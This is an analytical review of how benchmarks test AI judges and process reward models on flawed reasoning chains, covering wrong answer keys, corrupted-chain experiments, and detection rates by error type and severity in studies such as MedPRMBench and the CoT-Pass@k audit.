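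Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first check, the experts judged more than 92% of the question texts valid, but found 38.2% of the answer keys and 66.4% of the reference explanations wrong. These error rates are worrying for hard subsets of reasoning chains, which depend on both the key and the explanation.

These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. The auditors used answers from leading models as evidence when they looked for errors, so the corrected keys may lean towards those models' answers, which would inflate the gains. HLE questions are also obscure, and experts might make many mistakes in writing them even if nobody selected them by model failure. The Stanford AI Lab reports 88 invalid questions among 997 from GSM8K, an ordinary set of grade-school problems. HLE appears considerably worse, though the two audits used different criteria.

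ProcessBench shows a smaller sign of the same problem. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly from the two Olympiad-level sets, annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer did not match the key. Some of the keys may have been wrong, but the annotators may also have missed an error. Zheng and colleagues discarded these solutions.

Grading faults can also make a sound question look impossible. The Stanford researchers found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid as graded on a public leaderboard, nearly all because of grading faults such as rejecting "$4.00" when the key was "4". Answer format also seems to affect scores in medicine. When the MedPRMBench team asked models to reply with only the letter of an option, GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% on the exam set MedQA, below the much smaller Qwen3-8B at 74.2%. The team warns that this format disadvantages models that tend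 to explain their answers.

The Stanford researchers also look for bad questions by collecting many models' results and flagging questions where success correlates weakly or negatively with success on the rest of the test. They tried this on nine benchmarks, including one on medical reasoning, and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the worst benchmark, 84% of these were flawed. The method could help with questions that one probe fails and other models pass, but not with questions that every model fails, because a correlation requires results that vary.

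### How much expert review removes

MedPRMBench is better protected against bad questions than most benchmarks because physicians reviewed every candidate. They judged the reference reasoning faulty in 12.2% of records and supplied corrections. Expert-written explanations were faulty more often (17.7%) than generated ones (5.3%).

A second physician checked nearly every review. The team then asked three models to vote on each physician's correction and excluded the 1,600 candidates, out of about 15,000, whose corrections the models rejected. This probably removed many disputed questions, including some with wrong answer keys.

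In the illustration above, a review that caught three-quarters of the wrong keys would leave 10 among 105 selected questions, or just under 10%. That is a large improvement, but still twice the rate in the original pool. We do not know how many wrong keys the physicians caught. Their instructions were to check whether the reasoning steps were correct and the error labels accurate. A physician who disagreed with the key could have said so when judging the reasoning steps, but a reviewer who reads a fluent argument for the official answer may not question the answer itself.

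Some bad reference chains remain in the released test set. In one example that the team prints, about a woman with persistent jaw pain, two of the four steps in the supposedly correct chain read only "Standard processing applied." A judge could reasonably flag these steps, and it is hard to say what would make them medically correct.

As a further check, several current models could answer the zero-pass questions. When most agree on an answer that differs from the key, a physician could review the key without seeing the chain. This would take little work for a subset of 700 chains.

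### When the probe gets old

Zero-pass questions are those GPT-4o-mini could not answer, and current judges are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini. In the MedPRMBench team's tests, GPT-5.4 answered 92.1% of MedQA questions and 79.1% of those in MedMCQA, another of the benchmark's sources. Many zero-pass questions are probably easy for the best judges. On those questions, the judges should make fewer of the solving mistakes that led to false alarms in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

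Rerunning the filter with a newer probe, the obvious remedy, makes the problem with answer keys worse. A stronger model fails fewer sound questions but still fails most of those with wrong keys. In the illustration, this change raises the share of wrong keys from 30% to 68%. Each update of the probe would therefore need a new review of the keys.

Using a single probe model also ties the subset to that model's weaknesses. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong solutions when the solutions resemble their own, especially when the solutions come from a model in the same family. If related models also share gaps in medical knowledge, a subset built from an OpenAI model's failures could be harder for other OpenAI models. The results are inconclusive, because scores on the hard subset fell more for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 than for the average judge, but fell the most for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro.

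Averaging pass rates over many models, as Zhou and colleagues did, would reduce this dependence. Their results also suggest measuring difficulty separately for each judge, since the false alarms seem to come from questions the judge itself gets wrong. Builders could have each judge answer the questions before it sees any chains, then compare its error recall and correct-step acceptance between the questions it solved and those it failed.

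## Experiments that corrupt the reasoning and keep the answer

A judge that only compares answers will pass every chain that the answer-invariance filter keeps, so a rejection must be based on the steps. But judges also flag sound steps, so the inserted error may not be the cause. If a judge rejects 30% of corrupted chains and 30% of the clean versions, the errors did not raise its rejection rate. The gap between the two rates is therefore a better sign of whether the judge checks the steps than the rejection rate on corrupted chains alone.

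### Corrupting the chain and the answer separately

Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. It gives a lucky guess the same credit as sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter version, CoT-Pass@k ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), which counts a correct answer only if an AI judge also approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tests whether the judge catches flawed reasoning. It uses the metric's own prompt, which tells the judge to look for reasoning errors even when the final answer is correct.

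They started from 720 correct solutions that two small Qwen3.5 models had written for five mathematics tests in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They kept a clean copy of each solution and made four corrupted copies using fixed text-editing rules, with no language model involved:

- One copy has a single number changed, somewhere between 40% and 70% of the way through. The rule never picks a number that appears in the question or the answer.
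- One copy loses the last quarter of its reasoning, and the rule puts the original final answer back on the end.
- One copy has a wrong final answer after an untouched chain.
- One copy has the answer's value changed everywhere it occurs, always to the same wrong number, so the chain and the answer agree.

The wrong numbers are near misses, such as the right number with two digits swapped. Each of three judges read all 3,600 copies three times, and its majority verdict counted. The metric's specified judge is R1-distill, a model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of copies that each judge did not approve.

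| Copy | Final answer | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | 7.1% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| One number changed | Right | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| Last quarter deleted | Right | 14.9% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| Only the answer changed | Wrong | 81.9% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Answer changed throughout | Wrong | 75.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

No judge rejected the copies with a changed number more often than the clean ones. The sample is large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 1.5 points for the two larger judges, or about 5 points for R1-distill. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning raised rejections by 3 to 8 points, though some of that increase may be a reaction to the visible break in the text.

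The last row isolates the effect of agreement between chain and answer. When only the final answer is wrong, the chain leads to one number but the stated answer is another, and a judge can notice this mismatch without doing any mathematics. Changing the value throughout removes the mismatch and adds more wrong mathematics, so a judge that checks the mathematics should reject these copies at least as often as those where only the final answer is wrong. Qwen3.6's rejection rate was instead 20 points lower and V4-Flash's was 6.5 points lower, while R1-distill's was 9 points higher.

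Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the two larger judges' verdicts depend mainly on whether the chain agrees with the answer. This seems too strong, at least for V4-Flash, which rejected three-quarters of the consistent copies, where the chain and the wrong answer agree. It probably worked out the right answer itself, or checked the step that produces the answer. Qwen3.6 seems to rely more on whether the answer looks plausible. It approved 71% of the consistent copies when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, and 26% when the wrong answer was more than double the right one.

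Qwen3.6's verdicts depend partly on the chain. Among solutions with right answers, it approved 94.8% of those from current models but only 61.6% of those from the older Qwen2.5 models. The audit does not establish how many of these rejections were justified. With the higher approval rate, the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 shrank from 19.7 points for the older models to 4.1 for the current ones, so applying the judge now makes little difference to the score.

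### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A judge could overlook one wrong number in a long text and still notice when an argument makes no sense. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the argument and left the numbers mostly alone. They made 1,001 flawed solutions to grade-school and competition problems, all ending with the original answer, and checked each one by hand. They shuffled the steps in some solutions and left out an essential step in others. In a third group, they removed a fact from the question that the solution still relied on. For the rest, Gemini 3 Flash wrote circular arguments that assert the answer in academic language.

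Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The instructions included six graded examples, one of them a shuffled solution that earned a 1. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

All nine models gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When a flawed solution ended in the right answer, OpenAI's o1 caught the flaw 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. The models caught most circular arguments and did worst on missing steps.

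Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws. The team stresses how small this gap is compared with the models' gap. However, the people worked only on grade-school problems, while the models also had harder ones. The people also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while Claude Fable 5 marked down at most 9.5% of the sound solutions it saw, so it distinguished sound from flawed reasoning better than the people did, even on a harder mix of problems.

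Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer solutions has another weakness, because the two sets contain different errors. Wrong-answer solutions contain ordinary mistakes such as bad arithmetic, while right-answer solutions contain shuffled or missing steps. Models might reject shuffled steps less often, whatever the answer is. To isolate the answer's effect, the team needed to change only the answer.

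### Does the right answer cause the wrong verdict?

Sun and colleagues first used linear probes to study four open models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity, in this case whether the solution the model has just read is sound. They trained the probe on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions of these two kinds, but less than half of the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. As the model wrote out its evaluation of such a solution, the probe's estimated probability that the solution was sound rose from about 50% to over 80%.

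The probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of soundness, because the two always coincide in the training cases. If so, it would automatically fail on the fooled cases, which makes this result less informative. To check, the team trained a second probe with fooled cases included, and it still did little better than chance on them. They take this as evidence that a right answer corrupts the model's representation of the reasoning.

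The paper's breakdown by type of flaw suggests the opposite. GPT-oss-20B caught 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, while a probe trained on all the groups identified 84.0% of them. In these cases the model's internal activity apparently reflected the disorder, but the model accepted the solution anyway. For missing premises, the probe caught 66.4% and the model 68.2%, so the model may not have detected that a fact was missing.

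In a more direct, causal test, the team took flawed solutions that had fooled a model and raised the final answer by one. They recorded the model's internal activity at the position of this wrong answer, then inserted that activity while the model read the original solution, so that the model processed it as if it had ended in a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model's verdict changed from correct to incorrect.

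| Model | Wrong answer written in the text | Wrong answer's activity inserted at all layers | Inserted at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The verdict clearly depends on the answer. It is harder to conclude that the right answer had kept the model from detecting the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway. In one example from the paper, the altered model rejects an empty argument about an algebraic expression because the solution gives a coefficient of 22 where the model had calculated 21, but it still does not identify any problem with the argument. In a second example, the model still judges the answer correct and passes the solution again.

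A useful control would make the same change to sound solutions. If the verdicts changed just as often, the flaws in the reasoning would be contributing nothing to the rejections. The CoT-Pass@k audit did something close to this in plain text, and its judges rejected 29% to 82% of sound chains that had been given wrong answers. The models and problems differ, but these rates suggest that the wrong answer alone could explain many of the changed verdicts.

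Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also has this problem, even though PRMs score steps without writing out a solution of their own. It flagged 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, and it also flagged 20.7% of the sound solutions. It caught only 49% of the missing steps. Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is automatic training labels like Math-Shepherd's, which rate a step by whether a model continuing from it reaches the right answer. A strong model can fill the gap or put the steps back in order and still reach that answer, so a flawed step may be labeled correct.

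### One false step in a short chain

Judges do much better when the reasoning chain is short and the corrupted step matters. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions from PRM800K, with a median of 13 steps, in which human labellers had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, and left the later steps unchanged.

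In one test, the judge received only the steps up to and including the rewritten one, without the final answer. In another, it received the whole chain and had to identify the first step that did not follow.

| Judge | Rewritten step rejected, no answer in view | Same step rejected before rewriting | Whole corrupted chain rejected | Whole clean chain rejected | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
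| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

These judges rejected about nine in ten of the corrupted chains, even though the chains ended in the right answer. But they also rejected about half of the clean chains, so many of their objections to the corrupted ones could be about something other than the rewritten step. The share of chains in which the judge found the exact step, 56% to 68%, is a more trustworthy measure of how often the judges caught the injected error.

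The next table compares rejections of corrupted and clean chains in three of the studies. The limits for the two models in the third study come from the lowest score any of its nine models got on sound solutions.

| Study and edit | Judge | Corrupted rejected | Clean rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taşaltı and colleagues, one number changed | V4-Flash | 6.9% | 7.1% | −0.2 |
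| | Qwen3.6 | 1.8% | 2.2% | −0.4 |
| Mittal and Arike, one step rewritten | GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 34.4 |
| | o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 53.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, argument damaged | GPT-5 | 51.6% | At most 9.5% | At least 42.1 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | At most 9.5% | At least 73.9 |
| | People | 74.5% | 16.9% | 57.6 |

All these chains keep the right answer, yet the differences range from zero to over 70 points, so keeping the right answer does not by itself make an error hard to find. The kind of edit matters a great deal, and the length of the chain probably does too. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, the median solution was between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens long on four of the five tests (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). On the fifth, the median was 3,700 tokens, and the judges missed the changed numbers there too.

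*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, a benchmark for judging answers to questions with pictures. In 738 of its cases, the judge must choose the better of two solutions with the same final answer, one sound and the other a copy with a single kind of error inserted. The copies misread the picture, contain a fault in logic or have a small slip such as a misspelling or swapped digits.

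| Judge | Misread picture | Faulty logic | Small slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 95.6% | 97.9% | 80.2% |
| GLM-4.5V, without extended reasoning | 93.2% | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.5V, with extended reasoning | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |

The small Qwen model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the larger judges found nearly all the errors in logic. They were better at this than at choosing between a solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. When both solutions came from the same model, GPT-5 picked the correct one in 61.0% of the short pairs.

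There are probably two reasons why this result seems to be the reverse of what the other studies found. Chen and colleagues inserted their errors into solutions to fairly easy questions that several models had answered correctly. The two texts in each pair are also nearly identical, so the inserted error stands out as the place where they differ, whereas a judge that reads a single chain has no second text to compare it with.

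### Checking that the answer survives

A rule can check that the answer is unchanged by comparing the last line of the corrupted chain with the original answer. This takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it only shows that the chain states the right answer, which may no longer follow from the steps.

The earlier edit to the bus chain changed 138 people to 148 and carried the number forward, and the answer stayed the same because both groups need four buses. Suppose an editor instead writes 168 people at step 2 and leaves the later steps unchanged. The chain still ends at 1,250 dollars and passes the rule. But 168 people need five buses, which would cost 1,550 dollars with parking, so the chain reaches the right answer only because its later steps don't use the number from step 2.

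Mittal and Arike built all their corrupted chains this way, leaving the later steps unchanged. The copies with one changed number in the CoT-Pass@k audit work the same way. In both cases the conclusion restates the original one. Keeping the later steps can make an error easier to find, because the next step may visibly contradict it. In the bus chain, "168 people" would appear directly above a division of 138 by 40.

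Chen and colleagues told the editing model to keep the final answer unchanged, but in one of their examples the edit makes a different answer plausible. The question gives a family tree and asks how a disease is inherited. The original solution rules out a recessive gene on the X chromosome because a daughter has the disease and her father does not. The corrupted copy calls this child a son at the start. If only sons are affected, a recessive gene on the X chromosome could explain the pattern. The copy still concludes that the gene is not on a sex chromosome, because its later steps treat the child as a daughter. The editing model's output described the change as safe because this type of inheritance "works for either sex".

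A stricter check would hide the final answer and ask a model what answer follows from the corrupted steps. This would catch the bus chain with 168 people if the model followed the steps. But a capable model may notice the mistake, correct it and report 1,250, and the chain would pass the check. The model could also copy the answer from an earlier line, so the builder has to remove every mention of the answer. Taşaltı and colleagues cite Garcia (2026), who found that models reading a corrupted chain tend to follow the answer stated in it, and that small models do so most.

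The stricter check can also wrongly reject a chain whose answer survived the edit, because the model may make its own mistake on a hard question and reach a different answer. This could happen often, since hard subsets consist largely of questions that some model found difficult. Where the steps are plain arithmetic, a program that recalculates everything after the edit would avoid both problems.

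A model can also check the edits. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to alter ProcessBench solutions and measured how far the scores of two PRMs moved on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmless rewordings, GPT-4o also had to confirm that the calculations, results and conclusion were unchanged. For deliberate corruptions, it confirmed only that the corruption was present, not whether the answer still followed.

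### When an error changes nothing

An edit that affects no later step may be harmless, so it is unclear whether a judge should reject the chain. For example, Tiwari and colleagues corrupt a solution about remainders by adding a sentence that assumes two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation continues as before. Such corruptions lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. Rewordings lowered either score by at most 0.04.

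The Skywork model was trained to estimate how likely a solution is to succeed, and an unused assumption hardly affects that. The Qwen model was trained to find the first error. Both scores could therefore be reasonable, though Tiwari and colleagues treat the small drop as a weakness of the Skywork model. When they instead changed the numbers in the question, so that the old chain no longer answered it, the scores fell by 0.85 and 0.45.

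The review process also leaves this question open, because people inspected only the cases where the score had moved by more than 0.5. When a corruption barely changed a PRM's score, nobody checked whether it should have, yet these are the cases that look like the model's failures.

It helps to separate three kinds of doubtful step, because the case for rejecting each of them is different.

| Kind of step | Example in the bus chain | Is it true? | What is wrong with it? |
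|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | "138 is an even number" | Yes | It adds nothing |
| Unsupported | "So we need 4 buses", with the division left out | Yes | The reader has to supply the reason |
| False | "130 + 8 = 148" | No | The statement is wrong, even if the answer survives |

PRMBench counts redundant steps as faulty, but the case for rejecting them is weak, because a judge that accepts one has not missed a mistake in the reasoning.

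People disagree about how to judge unsupported steps. One solution in the study by Sun and colleagues concerns a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second 15 miles before the end. It says that 40 miles remain after the first stop and that the rider "therefore" covered 25 miles between the stops, but it leaves out the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the gap, attributed it to mental arithmetic by the student, and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as inventing an excuse for a flaw.

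Many teachers would probably also pass a solution with a missing step. People in the study who followed the same marking instructions as the models had close to chance accuracy on such solutions. If they pass about half of them, a judge that passes one has not clearly failed. The same doubt applies to another test by Mittal and Arike, who deleted 70% of the middle steps and asked judges to rate the completeness of what was left from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. The team took as correct the average rating of 2.2 that GPT-4.1 gave when it could see the deleted steps, but that rating is also only a model's output.

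Even if we set aside the missing and shuffled steps, the judges have a real weakness. When Sun and colleagues removed a fact from the question, the solution used a number that no longer had any basis there. The marking instructions give such solutions a 0, but three of the open models still passed between 27% and 37% of them.

False steps matter most for the CoT-Pass@k audit, where the judges completely ignored the changed numbers. Human reviewers do not usually excuse a false step because the final answer is right. The ProcessBench experts, for example, marked faulty steps in about half of the right-answer solutions to its hardest problems. However, a model had written those steps as part of its argument, whereas the audit changes a number picked at random from a long piece of thinking, which may include abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by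 hand whether the changed numbers carry into later steps, and they accept that a lenient reader might treat such a change as a slip.

The prompt asks the judge to list the issues it finds before giving a verdict. How often these lists mention the changed number would help show whether the judges missed the error or noticed it and didn't penalize it. Even if they missed it, a few of the changes may have been too trivial to matter. To check this, a person could look at a sample of the changes and record whether any later step uses the number.

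Human review would also help to explain the false alarms. PRM800K's labellers had approved every step in the clean chains used by Mittal and Arike, yet the judges flagged 40% to 55% of these chains. The judges may have flagged errors that did not exist, or they may have applied a stricter standard than the labellers and flagged true steps whose reasons were left out. Sorting a few hundred of these objections by whether the step was redundant, unsupported or false would show which explanation is right and how much of a judge's score depends on a convention that it was not given.

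Builders can avoid much of the dispute by requiring later steps to use the corrupted quantity, as those steps do when 148 people board four buses. The error is then part of the argument and cannot be dismissed as a stray remark. None of the five studies imposes this requirement. Doing so would probably leave far fewer chains, because an error that later steps use will usually change the answer.

### Errors that the filter leaves out

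The invariance filter removes every chain in which the error leads to a wrong answer. Most calculation mistakes do, so the errors that remain tend to be missing conditions, circular arguments or false remarks that the chain never uses again. How much the filter removes also depends on the form of the answer. If a question has four options, a fairly large mistake in a dose may still lead to the same option, whereas it would change an exact numerical answer. The same filter will therefore select different errors from a multiple-choice medical exam than from a set of mathematics problems.

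The judges in the audit did best on chains with wrong answers, so removing these chains will usually make a test harder, but also less representative of some uses of a judge. A developer with an answer key can catch wrong answers by simple comparison, so a step-by-step judge is useful mainly for the errors that the filter keeps. Without a key, as with a new medical case or an unsolved problem, the judge also has to catch errors that lead to a wrong conclusion, and a score on an answer-invariant subset does not measure that ability. R1-distill, for example, approved 71% of the solutions that had a wrong answer at the end of a sound chain, and a test made only of right answers would have missed this failure.

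## Experiments that vary the number, type and severity of errors

The overlap filter is based on the assumption that two errors in one step make the judge's task easier, and the severity filter on the assumption that a mild error is probably also subtle.

### Two clues in one step

Suppose an editor changes step 2 of the bus chain to "120 pupils + 8 teachers = 138 people". The new step contradicts step 1, which gave 130 pupils, and its sum is also wrong, since 120 and 8 make 128. A judge will flag the step whether it redoes the addition or only compares the number of pupils with step 1, so we cannot tell from the flag alone which check it made.

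Putting two errors in one step also raises the detection rate, even if the judge is no better at detecting either one. If a judge notices contradictions 60% of the time and wrong sums 60% of the time, independently, it will flag a step that contains both 84% of the time. On such steps, a benchmark that reports recall by error type would show 84% for each type.

Faulty steps in MedPRMBench often seem to have more than one error type. Those in its test set have 29,169 type labels, or about 1.3 per faulty step if 37% of the 59,174 steps in corrupted chains are faulty, as estimated earlier. If no step has more than two labels, about a third of the faulty steps have two. This is surprising because Zheng and colleagues preferred to place errors at different steps when they combined them. Much of the overlap may come from the physicians, who could change the type labels during their review.

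### One error or several in a chain

The overlap filter allows several errors in a chain if they fall on different steps. Socratic-PRMBench avoids this by inserting only one type of error into each chain. A single error can still make several steps faulty, and chains average 3.0 faulty steps out of 8.7.

Solutions written by models often contain more than one type of error. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had experts label every step of 2,400 solutions to science problems, most written by ten models. The solutions had an average of 1.5 types of error and as many as five. The benchmark contains only these natural errors, but for part of a separate training set the team had GPT-4o insert several errors at random into correct solutions. They acknowledge that the inserted errors may be less realistic than natural ones.

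ProJudge also asks the judge to name the type of each error, which is one way to find out which clue it used. GPT-4o correctly marked 85.1% of steps as right or wrong, but named the correct type for only 44.9% of the errors. It did best on reasoning errors (52.9%) and badly on misread pictures (9.6%). A low figure can mean that the judge missed errors or that it noticed them but misnamed them.

MedPRMBench's editing models inserted up to three types of error into each chain. Chains in the final test set average 3.3 types, presumably because physicians added some. Mixing types in this way makes it hard to study any one of them. Of the 1,487 training chains that contained a contradiction between steps, only nine contained no other type of error. A PRM trained with these chains scored 2.6 points lower at catching contradictions than one trained without them, and Zheng and colleagues say they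 cannot tell whether the contradictions or the accompanying errors caused the drop.

An experiment on how the number of errors affects detection could use four versions of the same chain: one with error A, one with error B, one with both at separate steps, and one with both in the same step. It would then compare how often the judge flags the step with error A in each version that contains it. Comparing how often the judge rejects the whole chain would be misleading, because two separate errors give it two chances to do so. MedPRMBench's construction produced single-error and combined versions of many chains, but its test set keeps only one corrupted chain per question.

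A judge that finds one error may become more likely to flag other steps, or it may stop checking for more errors. The PRM trained on MedPRMBench raised most of its false alarms in chains that contained an error, which fits the first possibility.

### Which types judges miss

Zheng and colleagues report results by error type in two ways. A "slice" score covers every step of every chain that contains a given type of error, while attributed recall counts only the steps labeled with that type. They report slice scores for all judges but attributed recall only for the PRM they trained.

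| Type of error | Frontier critics, PRMScore on the slice | Trained PRM, recall on the slice | Trained PRM, attributed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 64.5 | 78.7% | 94.6% |
| Distractor | 67.0 | 79.9% | 95.5% |
| Invented patient information | 70.0 | 77.5% | 86.4% |
| False medical claim | 70.6 | 73.2% | 67.2% |
| Contradiction between steps | 71.0 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skipped prerequisite | 71.4 | 68.2% | 53.4% |
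| Neglected safety check | 72.9 | 71.4% | 68.8% |

The critics' scores are averages over the nine frontier judges. Redundant steps and distractors are the two hardest types of error for them. The trained PRM catches almost all errors of these two types but misses nearly half of the skipped prerequisites, such as ordering a scan with contrast dye without first checking the patient's kidneys.

Slices understate the differences between error types because each slice also includes errors of other types. Only about a third of the faulty steps in the skipped-prerequisite slice are labeled as skipped prerequisites. The PRM caught 53% of those and, by a rough calculation, 75% of the rest, which gives the 68% in the table. The same calculation for the redundancy slice gives about 67% for the steps that are not redundant. The errors that accompany redundant steps therefore seem harder to catch than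 average, at least for this PRM, and could account for part of the critics' low score on that slice.

Attributed recall does not solve the double-clue problem, because a step with two labels counts towards both types. False alarms also cannot be divided by type, since a sound step has no error type.

A judge can also catch a type of error without having the skill that the type's name implies. The trained PRM caught 81.0% of the steps that apply medical knowledge unsuited to the patient, such as an adult dose for a child. A judge has to read about the patient to detect this error properly. But when the team replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same source, the PRM's verdicts stayed the same on 96.6% of these steps and on 96.7% of all steps. Some steps state general facts that hold for any patient, but many should have become wrong once the question changed. The PRM probably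 relies mostly on the text of the reasoning chain.

Skipped prerequisites are hard to detect partly because the evidence is missing from the text. They are also hard to label. MedPRMBench's automatic check compares the original and edited versions of a reasoning chain and marks replaced or inserted steps. If the editor only deletes a step, the check finds no changed step and discards the chain. The skipped prerequisites that remain in the benchmark must therefore come with some other change in wording or a label that a physician added.

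### Are redundant steps hard to notice?

Socratic-PRMBench shows redundancy more clearly because each chain has one type of error. Li and colleagues divide reasoning into stages and insert different errors at each stage. The table averages the PRMScores of their five prompted critics: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

| Stage of reasoning | Something superfluous | Something missing | Something wrong |
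|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the problem into parts | 62.2 | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| Collecting relevant facts | 55.9 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| Choosing premises for a deduction | 68.6 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| Combining earlier conclusions | 60.0 | 76.6 | 91.6 |

Redundancy has the lowest average at every stage, though it is not the lowest for every judge. Li and colleagues suggest that redundant steps look more normal than other errors, so judges that rely on surface cues miss them.

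Another explanation is that the critics see the step but don't consider it an error. In MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues define a faulty step as one with a factual mistake, flawed clinical logic, a missing prerequisite or a contradiction with the case. An unnecessary scan for a patient with obvious appendicitis arguably fits none of these. The PRM learned from labelled examples that such steps count as errors, which would explain why it catches 94.6% of them. This ability seems specific to these medical chains, because redundancy is the PRM's weakest category on the mathematical chains of PRMBench, with a PRMScore of 52.8.

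Judges in Socratic-PRMBench also did worse on errors made early in a chain. For example, the five critics averaged about 63 on errors in restating the problem and 78 on errors in combining conclusions. The groups' different shares of faulty steps (49% and 24%) explain little of this gap. A judge that catches 63% of faulty steps and accepts 84% of sound ones, which is typical of these critics, would score about 73 on the first group and 72 on the second.

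How the steps after an error are labelled may matter more. An error in restating the problem affects most of the steps that follow, so a judge that flags the original error but accepts the correct deductions from it would lose points on each of those steps. Li and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to training data dominated by deductions, and note that o3-mini and the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, tend to flag errors too late in the chain.

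Redundant steps may also explain much of the fall in scores on MedPRMBench's hard subset. The table compares each judge's drop in PRMScore on chains that contain a redundant step with its drop on the hard subset.

| Judge | Full test set | Chains with a redundant step | Drop on those chains | Drop on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.6 | 55.4 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 68.0 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
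| GPT-5.2 | 74.6 | 66.3 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.4 | 63.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the other three | 71.2 | 65.0 | 6.2 | about 1.1 |

Among the six judges listed by name, the two drops correlate at about 0.9. The other three judges lost somewhat less on the hard subset than expected from this pattern. Drops on chains with distractors show no such pattern. Of the same six judges, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped the most on those chains but lost almost nothing on the hard subset.

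The filters could well favor redundant steps, because an extra step rarely changes the final answer and an unnecessary test probably gets a low severity weight. But chains with redundant steps have more faulty steps than average (4.3 compared with 3.3), which raises their severity score. These chains make up 24% of the full test set. If they made up about 43% of the hard subset, that alone would account for the whole observed fall of roughly 1.5 points in the average score.

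This correlation comes from a few judges, some of them related, so it could be a coincidence. Counting the redundant steps in the subset would largely settle the question. If their share is that high, the lower scores may mostly reflect disagreement about whether an unnecessary step is an error.

### Severe errors and subtle errors

An error can be severe or trivial, and either kind can be easy or hard to notice:

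| | Easy to notice | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Prescribing amoxicillin just after noting a penicillin allergy | Writing a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold error |
| Trivial | Misspelling a common word | Giving the patient's age as 46 instead of 47 when it doesn't affect treatment |

Zheng and colleagues caution that they have not validated low severity as a measure of subtlety. The severity score rises with the share of faulty steps, which is plausibly related to subtlety because a judge has fewer chances to notice an error when fewer steps are faulty. The score also includes terms for safety and error type, which have no obvious connection to how noticeable an error is.

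The results by error type don't support a general link between severity and detection either. A redundant step, such as an unnecessary scan, is usually less serious than a neglected safety check. The frontier critics caught fewer of the faulty steps in chains with redundant steps (56.2% on average) than in chains with neglected safety checks (76.2%). The trained PRM showed the opposite pattern, catching 78.7% in chains with redundant steps and 71.4% in chains with neglected safety checks.

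Comparing detection across severity levels would be more direct, but MedPRMBench has too few mild errors. A separate rule labels each chain as minor, moderate, major or critical, and 97.3% of the test chains are major or critical. Only 17 are minor, so a judge's PRMScore on them would have a standard error of about five points.

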